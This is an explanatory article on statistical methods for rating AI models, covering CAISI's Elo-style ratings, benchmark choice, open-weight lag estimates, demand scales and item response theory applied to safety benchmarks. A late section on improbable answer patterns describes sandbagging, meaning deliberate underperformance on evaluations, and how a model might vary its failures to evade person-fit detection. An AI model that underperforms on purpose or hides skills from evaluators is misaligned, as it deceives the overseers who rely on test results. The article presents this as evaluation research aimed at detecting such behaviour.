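| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
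|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly predicted) | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
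| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **Rating** | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds of passing any given task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek passes half the time, GPT-5.5 should pass 93% of the time.

No benchmark in the table shows a gap that large, except OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes and so has infinite odds. On the hacking challenges, 71% against 32% is only a fivefold difference in odds. The ratings can still be right, because tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose a third of the tasks are easy, a third medium and a third hard, with 4 log-odds units between levels. Two models 460 points apart lie equally far above and below the medium level. The stronger model passes nearly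 all the easy tasks, 79% of the medium ones and 6% of the hard ones. The weaker one passes 94%, 21% and almost none. Their total scores are 62% and 38%, a 2.6-fold difference in odds, although their odds differ 14-fold on every task. CAISI's points therefore describe single tasks, and predicting benchmark scores from them requires allowing for the spread of difficulty.

### Ratings and averages on the same data

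On the eight benchmarks that both models completed, DeepSeek averages 75.4% and GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8%. The ratings give the same order, 800 to 749. Averaging each model's available scores reverses the order, with mini at 72.8% and DeepSeek at 72.1%. As in the three-system example, the reversal comes from one missing hard test. Mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the hardest benchmarks in the table, because of technical problems with the run.

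Averaging only the shared benchmarks also corrects the order, and it is much simpler. With two models and one missing score, it discards only one benchmark. With 35 models, few benchmarks may have results for all of them, and the evaluator would have to discard the rest. A rating can use ARC-AGI-2 results for the models that have them and roughly predict the missing score. Mini is rated 51 points below DeepSeek, so it should score around 40% on ARC-AGI-2, which would lower its average over all nine benchmarks to about 69%.

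The ratings' agreement with the repaired average is not strong evidence that the ratings are accurate. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54 points. CAISI calls the two models similar. The fit also included seven benchmarks that are not in the table.

The check is also partly circular, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of the hacking benchmark and used the rating model to fill in the rest. This method estimates a system's ability from the tasks it attempted, then uses the difficulties of the remaining tasks to predict how many it would have passed. DeepSeek's 32% therefore depends partly on the method that the average is supposed to check. Without the hacking benchmark, DeepSeek still leads on the shared tests, by 81.6% to 78.6%.

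CAISI did not report how many challenges DeepSeek attempted, or whether it predicted the remaining results from the model's general ability or only from its hacking results. If a model is unusually good at hacking, a score imputed from its general ability will understate that skill. The rating doesn't need imputed results, because the likelihood is calculated only from observed ones.

Ratings and averages differ more in the size of the gaps between models than in the models' order. On the eight shared benchmarks, DeepSeek's average is 45% of the way from mini's to Opus 4.6's, but its rating is only 20% of the way. Most of this difference comes from weighting domains equally rather than from the 1PL formula. Three of the eight benchmarks test mathematics, where DeepSeek always scores higher than Opus 4.6, and a plain average gives all three full weight. If we average the benchmarks within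 each domain first, and then average the domains, DeepSeek is 28% of the way.

### Eight months or two

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In its own technical report, DeepSeek rated the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's scores show that the choice of tests can make DeepSeek look about equal to Opus 4.6 or behind it. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the two science benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. On the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. DeepSeek's report did not include these last three benchmarks. CAISI committed to its whole suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks after seeing the results, but it still had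 to choose the suite.

Contamination could explain part of the difference, because a developer can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. PortBench is private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are semi-private, meaning that only a few outside parties may have seen them. The scores on the two software benchmarks are, by themselves, weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers. DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and by 16 on the private one, PortBench. In log-odds, the second gap is more than twice the first. But GPT-5.4 mini shows almost exactly the same pattern, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Either both developers' models benefited from training on public tests, or porting programs is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

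A rating model estimates one difficulty per task for all systems, so it can correct for a developer that reports only easy tests. It can't correct for tests that are easier for that developer's model than for others, whether because the model was trained on the answers or because it was trained on similar questions. Evaluators have to address this in the data, by using private tasks and a test suite chosen in advance.

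The choice of tests also affects the estimated lag far more than statistical noise does. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 58 points a month. The 28-point margin on DeepSeek's rating therefore equals about two weeks of progress, while the two sets of benchmarks gave lag estimates that differed by six months. A lag in months at least does not depend on the scale's unit, so it is more robust than a slope.

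### Criticism of the suite and the scaffold

Brand and Lambert (2026), in the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the large gap in Elo points came from DeepSeek's low scores on three benchmarks. They noted that one score was extrapolated, one came from a private benchmark, and CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

In the published scores, with each domain counting equally, GPT-5.5 averages 83% and DeepSeek 63%. The hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for almost 90% of that difference. The gap could still be real, because both models score at least 90% on four of the other six benchmarks, which leaves those tests little room to show a large difference. A private benchmark also protects against contamination, the main weakness of DeepSeek's own comparison. But the size of the gap depends mostly on three benchmarks,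 and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in one of them.

Their second objection is that CAISI's scaffold is too simple. It lets a model run commands in a loop until its budget runs out, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would let each model use the scaffold and prompts that suit it best. A simple scaffold probably lowers every model's score, but it changes the gap only if some models lose more than others, and Brand and Lambert did not show which side loses more. They also disagree about the gap itself. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in true performance, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

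CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly, but its later work shows that prompts can matter a lot. When it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a custom prompt from the developer on the mathematics benchmarks and reported that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of success by a factor of 3.6, so when a model scores near the top of a test, even the effect of answer format can look like a large difference in skill.

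Fixed budgets are similarly a poor guide to the worst a model could do, because an attacker can run it for longer. They are still a good basis for comparing models, because they stop a developer from getting a higher rating by using more computation. Equal token budgets can cost different amounts of money. DeepSeek was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, and the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

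### A separate scale for cyberattacks

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 17 July. This time CAISI fitted an overall scale and a cyber scale separately. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on the overall scale and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the cyber scale. It therefore lagged by about six months overall and four in cyber.

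Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, so the cyber lag matters for security in a way that the general lag doesn't. The general rating would have suggested that defenders had about two months longer than the cyber rating did. Both lags are in months, so they can be compared, but 900 points on one rating scale can't be compared with 900 on the other because each scale was fitted to its own tasks and has its own zero.

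For the cyber tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This avoids the problem that refusals cause in ratings from human votes. The scores on the two main benchmarks were as follows.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
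| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, but somewhat behind it on the hacking challenges, so even a cyber-only scale mixes abilities that don't rise together. The fit also used two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which help link new models to old ones.

Private tasks again gave a less favorable comparison than the developer's own. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May.

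The scale changed between the two reports, so the drop in China's estimated overall lag from eight months to six doesn't by itself show that the gap narrowed. The second report dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks for which both Chinese models have scores, GLM-5.2 averages 76.8% and DeepSeek 75.3%. That difference is small given that CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek with GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. To measure whether the gap narrowed, CAISI would have to date both models using the same fit.

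### Trend lines and their bands

CAISI draws one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models. Each line uses only frontier models, which CAISI defines as those rated higher than any earlier model from the same country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so the jump that came with reasoning models does not affect the slopes.

Around each line is a shaded region called a Working–Hotelling band. An ordinary 95% confidence interval describes where the true line lies at one chosen date. A reader who looks along the whole chart is making many such judgments at once, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is higher than 5%. The band is wide enough to cover the entire line 95% of the time:

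band at a date = fitted line ± √(2F) × standard error of the line at that date

F comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of models. With ten frontier models, the multiplier is 2.99, compared with 2.31 for an ordinary interval, so the band is about 30% wider. It is narrowest near the middle of the dates and widens towards both ends. A proposed straight trend that leaves the band anywhere can be rejected at the 95% level.

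The band is a sensible way to show which rates of progress fit the data. It shows uncertainty about the position of the trend line, so a single new model can fall outside it without contradicting the trend. It also depends on the assumptions that progress is linear on the Elo scale and that the benchmarks are the right ones. A different set of benchmarks could move the whole line, and the band does not reflect that possibility.

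### Other estimates and later reports

Estimates from other indices are mostly shorter than eight months. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's general index, on which the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On a different index, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. As Ergo shows, not all open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures do not measure quite the same gap as CAISI's.

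The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 is at the low end of this range. The estimates come from different tasks and models, so their rough agreement is better evidence than the precision of any one of them.

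The British and American institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based its cyber rating only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes gave the rating a wider confidence interval because it relied on a single benchmark. The interval can account for the small number of tasks, but not for the skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

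Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's assessment six days earlier had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9, so the two reports differ by more than that error would suggest. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target software executed, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But in a separate simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, an evaluator with only the ExploitBench rating would not have known that Kimi K3 could finish an attack this long.

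This report, which the institutes updated on 12 August, appears to be the last to include one of CAISI's ratings. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed news that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after that. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and reported informally to a White House office. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still issues some guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft in late November, but the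 draft does not rate models.

In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its rating method "in the near future", but it does not seem to have published one. The closest work is an earlier paper on statistical models for AI evaluation, by CAISI and another NIST laboratory, which NIST announced in *New Report* in February 2026. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and estimated how difficult each question was and how accurately a model would answer similar questions outside the benchmark. It is still unclear from the paper how CAISI's scale handles partial scores. The 1PL formula describes passes and failures, but PortBench reports the share of hidden checks that a rewritten program passes, and ExploitBench awards up to 16 separate flags for each software flaw. Flags for the same flaw are not independent, since a model usually has to earn the easier ones before the harder ones.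 If CAISI counts each flag as a separate task, its error bars for cyber ability are too narrow.

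## Ratings with more than one ability

Even CAISI's separate cyber scale combines skills that don't always improve together. A researcher can estimate several abilities for each system at once instead of fitting a new scale for every field.

### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory extends the 2PL model. Each system has several abilities, and each task has a slope for each of them:

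log-odds of passing = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d

Here d measures how easy the task is for a system whose abilities are all zero. With a single ability, this is the 2PL formula with d equal to −ab.

Suppose a hacking task draws on programming and security knowledge, with a slope of 1 for each and a d of −2. System A has abilities of 3 and −1, and system B has 1 and 1. Both have log-odds of 0, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of success. A's programming makes up for its poor security knowledge, which is plausible if either skill is enough to complete the task. If the task needs both, multiplying a separate chance for each skill is better. With a difficulty of 1 for each skill, A has an 88% chance on programming and 12% on security, or about 10% overall. B has 50% on each, or 25% overall. The choice between these models matters for dangerous capabilities, because one missing skill may be enough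 to stop an attack.

Rating more abilities takes more data because each one adds a slope to every task. A test of 1,000 tasks has 2,000 task parameters with one ability and 6,000 with five, all of which must be estimated from the same results. Each ability also needs enough tasks that measure it. If a system passes such tasks half the time, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.2 log-odds units with 100 tasks and about 0.63 with ten.

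The results also don't determine what the abilities are. Scores for programming and security might describe a group of systems exactly as well as scores for overall skill and for the difference between programming and security. Researchers have to choose one description, or decide in advance which tasks depend on which ability.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities in advance. A language model listed the abilities each question requires, and experts checked its work. The researchers then estimated how strong 41 language models were in each ability. When they predicted results on unseen questions from the same benchmark, they ranked a question the model passed above one it failed 80 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, and only 19 of the 35 abilities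 had more than ten in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from different benchmarks agreed at least moderately.

### Eighteen scales of demand

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each task and rate its demands on 18 scales. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), doesn't estimate difficulty from results.

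Eleven of the scales cover general skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a task harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that similar tasks appeared in the system's training data. Volume is the amount of work. If a system gets 95% of simple sums right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although the tenth sum needs no more mathematics than the first. A nineteenth measure records how hard it is to guess the right answer, and multiple-choice questions score low on it.

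Each scale has a rubric, a guide that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high, or beyond) and gives three example tasks for each level. On the knowledge scales, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate education. In one well-known psychological test, the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This test might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

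To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can do a task at a given level, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They did not calibrate the levels on real people. They also argue that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, but their rule doesn't support this. Each step up makes success ten times rarer, which gives a clear meaning to the difference between two levels but not to their ratio.

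GPT-4o rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 50 tasks per scale, with three people rating each task, and discussed any task on which their ratings differed by two or more levels. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings. The researchers' agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as their designers did, but it doesn't show that the levels are right.

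The ratings help explain why a model can score very differently on benchmarks that researchers have all used to test reasoning. A small model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. The two halves of OlymMATH differ mainly in how much reasoning they demand. GPQA demands less reasoning than even the easy half, but much more knowledge of science. A single difficulty per benchmark could reproduce these four scores, but it would wrongly predict the same pattern for a model that knew more science and reasoned less well.

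### From demands to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the tasks that have no higher level on any other scale. For logical reasoning at level 4, for example, they keep tasks at level 4 for logic and at most level 4 for everything else. They calculate the pass rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. In an example from the first version (2025), a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

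Llama 3.1 405B passed 62% of the tasks testing knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 task would lower its overall pass rate to below 40%, but its pass rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Testing another model doesn't change the existing levels or curves either, because the levels come from the text of the tasks and each model's curve uses only that model's results. METR's horizons have the same advantage, since they take difficulty from human working time, but joint fits do not. Zhou and colleagues point to two earlier studies that looked for the basic abilities behind language models' scores. The first found three abilities and the second, only months later, found just one, probably because the researchers had tested different models.

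New tasks can still shift the scores. A model might pass 80% of level 4 logic tasks that need little else, but only 40% of those that also need level 4 knowledge. If half the test's level 4 logic tasks need both, the model passes 60% of them. If new tasks raise that share to three quarters, the pass rate drops to 50%, and the estimated ability in logic falls although the model's reasoning hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which demands occur together in the test's tasks.

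Ability estimates are also weak at the top of the scale. A model that passes 90% of the tasks at level 3 and 70% at level 5 has an estimated ability of about 6.3, but it has never attempted a task rated above 5. The best of the 15 models in the paper already had estimated abilities above the level of any task they had attempted. The strongest of them was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

### Predicting success on new tasks

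If the levels measure what makes tasks hard, they should predict which new tasks a model will pass. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success from each task's 19 ratings. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text. The table shows how often each method ranked a task the model passed above one it failed, weighted by the models' accuracy. The last row comes from asking GPT-4o to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 5.

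| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Trained Llama model | about 84% | 79% | lower |
| One overall difficulty rating | 73% | 70% | 70% |

The average score, which gives every task the same chance of success, would get 50%. The demand ratings also produced the most realistic probabilities. On familiar tasks, these probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 points for the trained Llama model.

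A single overall rating already reached 70% on new benchmarks, where prediction is hardest, and separating the demands added about 5 points. Six of the ratings alone reached 74%. A version that used only atypicality, volume and guessability, which don't measure skills, also reached 74% on familiar tasks but fell to 64% on new benchmarks. This suggests that the scales carry information about skills, but the test doesn't show that all 18 are necessary.

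These predictions didn't use the ability profiles either. The program learned how ratings relate to success directly from each model's past results. Separately, Zhou and colleagues tried a fixed formula that converted each difference between a model's ability and a task's demand into a chance of success, then averaged the chances. The best version ranked tasks correctly 76% of the time, on the same tasks used to estimate the abilities. That version gave low chances extra weight, which suggests that a serious weakness on one scale is hard to make up for on the others.

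### When the rater misjudges difficulty

A joint fit lowers a task's estimated difficulty if every model passes it, whereas ADeLe keeps the level the rater assigned.

As with METR's human timings, a constant error would matter little, because the gaps between models would still be correct. Random mistakes are worse, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones and flatten the curve. Mistakes that grow with difficulty would distort a trend. If the rater couldn't see why the hardest tasks are hard and labeled them level 4, the strongest models would fail more level 4 tasks than they should, and progress would look slower than it was.

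Difficulty ratings are hardest to check on the hardest tasks. The researchers who rated tasks by hand said that some were beyond their expertise. Both they and GPT-4o gave several questions the highest level for some kind of demand, but GPT-4o then answered those questions correctly. One was a multiple-choice question about how to treat back pain in a patient with bone cancer. Either the raters had overestimated the difficulty or the model got lucky.

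Replacing the rater can also change the scores, even when the tasks and models stay the same. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's, and its ratings predicted success about equally well. A much smaller Llama model's agreement was 0.74, and its ratings predicted success less well. OpenAI's content filters kept GPT-4o from rating a few of these ordinary benchmark tasks, and they would probably block far more tasks that test dangerous capabilities, such as those about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

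A rating based on content can also miss a difference between people and machines. If a type of task looks easy by the rubric but language models usually fail it, ADeLe gives a good model a lower ability score without showing why. Zhou and colleagues expect to add scales as such gaps appear. The current scales cover only text and don't measure tool use or navigation, so they leave out much of what an agent needs to carry out an attack.

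### Progress on the demand scales

By 2026, researchers had combined the 18 scales into ten groups and plotted the ability profiles of 21 language models against their release dates. The best scores rose along roughly straight lines in every group except attention. The leading models had passed level 5 in all ten groups.

The same method can place people on the scales. The researchers used published results from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds to work out a profile for a pupil at about the top 20%. The best language models reached that level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales where a comparison was possible.

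On the volume scale, each level above the lowest ones represents about ten times as much human working time as the one below. A straight line on this scale means that task length grows exponentially, as METR found with different tasks and a different method. This agreement is good evidence for exponential growth in general, but weak evidence about its recent pace. The newest models' scores lie beyond the hardest tasks in the test, and the data include no Claude models, so an acceleration at the frontier could easily go unnoticed.

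### Looking for abilities in safety results

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the abilities in the results. They collected answers from up to 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, handles health questions appropriately, and tells the truth.

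These benchmarks measure behaviour, not dangerous capability. A high score for refusing harmful requests does not show what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A weak model that agrees to help with a cyberattack but writes useless code would get a low score although it poses little danger. "Ability" in this study means only a tendency to respond in the way a benchmark counts as correct.

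Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave eight ability estimates for each language model. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that can reproduce the correlations between many measurements. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three 77%.

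They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusals of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

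An average hides this trade-off. The table shows three invented models.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average | Average with a second harm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 35% | 65% | 75% |
| Moderate | 70% | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |

The strict and moderate models have the same average, though users would find them very different. If a second test of harmful requests is added, with the same results as the first, the strict model moves well ahead and a model that refuses everything ties with the moderate one. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same problem with near-copies in game suites, but here the extra test also favours one side of a trade-off.

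With the score on OR-Bench-Hard reversed, a higher score means a stricter model on all three real benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could then recover the models' ranking on the combined score much more accurately from 25 questions. But the combined score now measures strictness, and nobody wants a model to be as strict as possible. A developer still has to decide how many refused harmless requests are worth one refused harmful request, because statistical methods can't determine that.

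### Two factors or three

The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their result by fitting the multidimensional formula directly to 5,055 questions, using the 134 models with complete results. The table gives the number of question parameters. It also gives the typical probability, calculated from the published likelihoods, that the fit assigned to the actual responses of models left out of the fitting. BIC is a score that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better.

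| Abilities | Question parameters | Typical probability of the actual response | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,110 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 15,164 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 20,217 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 25,269 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

Adding a second ability improves predictions by 1.4 percentage points, a third by 0.7 and a fourth by 0.3. Each adds about 5,000 parameters, and the model with two abilities has the best BIC. The gains are small because one ability already predicts most responses, but with more than 670,000 responses, the 1.4-point gain is far too large to be chance.

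The third factor may also reflect how answers are scored rather than what its name suggests. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular phrases. Models that word their refusals in a standard way could do well on both for that reason alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

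### Evidence against equal slopes

The 1PL model assumes that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. A statistical test rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10^−109. A task's slope measures how sharply it separates systems, and within each benchmark the steepest slopes were roughly ten times the shallowest.

Equal slopes still had the better BIC on seven of the eight benchmarks, because the penalty for hundreds of extra parameters outweighed the closer fit of varying slopes. The slopes do differ, but fewer than 200 models are too few to estimate them well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed this by splitting the models in half and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of their slope in the other. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to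 68%. The difficulty of estimating slopes supports CAISI's choice of 1PL for its much smaller group of models.

### Shorter safety tests

Slopes help evaluators choose which questions to ask. In the 2PL model, the information from one response is

information = a² × P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of passing. If that chance is 50%, a question with a slope of 2 gives as much information as sixteen questions with a slope of 0.5. An adaptive test starts with an informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and then picks the question that would be most informative at the new estimate.

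On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten questions chosen this way estimated a model's full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions. Using so few questions reduces testing by 97 to 99%. The advantage over random selection fades in longer tests, and with 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found similar reductions in testing, from 80% to 99.7%, on another set of safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Their ability estimates also revealed differences between models whose raw scores were all near the maximum.

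Short tests let a developer check a model many times during training instead of once at the end. But ten questions that predict the average score can easily miss a rare failure that may matter more for safety, such as always complying with one kind of harmful request.

### Improbable patterns of answers

A fitted model also shows which patterns of results are surprising. If a system with an ability of 0 attempts two tasks of difficulty −2 and two of difficulty 2, the 1PL model gives it a 60% chance of passing both easy tasks and failing both hard ones. The chance of the reverse is 0.02%, about 3,000 times smaller. Both patterns give the same average score and the same ability estimate.

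Person-fit statistics measure this kind of surprise:

person fit = (log-likelihood of the results − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

The expected value is calculated for a system with the same estimated ability, and a strongly negative result means the pattern is improbable. School examiners use such statistics to look for cheating and careless answers. For AI, they might help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A system hiding a skill would have to choose carefully which tasks to fail so that its failures looked natural.

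Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the idea by instructing models to behave differently because they were being evaluated. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would be wrongly flagged. Person fit flagged more than 90% of about 60 runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour throughout, because a consistent change looks like a different level of ability. Comparing the model's ability estimate with its earlier one flagged 84% of those runs.

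A 10% false alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Among 1,000 models of which ten were sandbagging, the test would catch about nine and wrongly flag 99 others. An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove deception. Honest models with unusual combinations of skills could also set off the test. For example, a specialist that passes hard security tasks and fails easy general ones has a pattern of results that is improbable under any rating model that assumes a single ability.

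The experiment also differs from the case that worries evaluators most. The models followed a simple prompt to be more cautious than usual, which made them appear safer than they were but did not make them hide a dangerous skill. A model that its developer had trained to evade detection, or that had learned to do so by itself, might vary its answers more cleverly. The study shows that naive sandbagging leaves traces in the pattern of answers, but a normal pattern is not good evidence that a system is performing as well as it can.

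Evaluators can use the same data to detect whether a model has changed while keeping its name. One online service gave different results on a third of TruthfulQA's questions after two months, when ordinary variation would have changed only 2%. Ratings that link old and new tests through a model that took both assume that the model stayed the same. Evaluators should check this assumption by repeating some of the old questions when they can reach the model only through a company's servers.

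## Tests in which the true abilities are known

The true ability of a real AI system is unknown, so evaluators can't directly check whether a rating is right. In a simulation, a researcher chooses each system's ability, generates results from it, and checks how well a method recovers the chosen values. With real data, researchers can run a weaker test by checking whether ratings predict something measured separately, such as a model's rank on another benchmark.

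### Averages when results are missing

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, compared raw averages with the 2PL model in four simulated tests. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders of the systems, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Simulated test | Results present | Difficulty gap, easiest to hardest | Averages | 2PL |
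|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on GLUE, an older benchmark | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in different hospitals | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products against cyberattacks | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Average scores were bound to do well on the complete data. Under the 2PL model, a more able system is more likely to succeed on every task, so its expected average is also higher, and only chance can put two systems in the wrong order.

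The security test had eight products and six kinds of attack. Kang gave one weak product, with an ability of −0.5, only the three easiest attacks. By the 2PL formula, it should stop 58% of these, but only 31% across all six kinds. The strongest product did not face the two easiest attacks, which lowered its expected average from 89% to 84%. Ranking by average put the second-best product fifth and the third-best first. Each product faced each of its attacks 500 times, so chance had little effect and more trials of the same pairs would not have helped. The averages did equally badly in all 20 runs.

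Kang then tried 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty. The averages' rank correlation fell to 0.24 when 70% of the results were missing, the difficulty gap was 5 and whether a result was missing depended on difficulty. It never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The 2PL model's rank correlation stayed at 0.993 or above.

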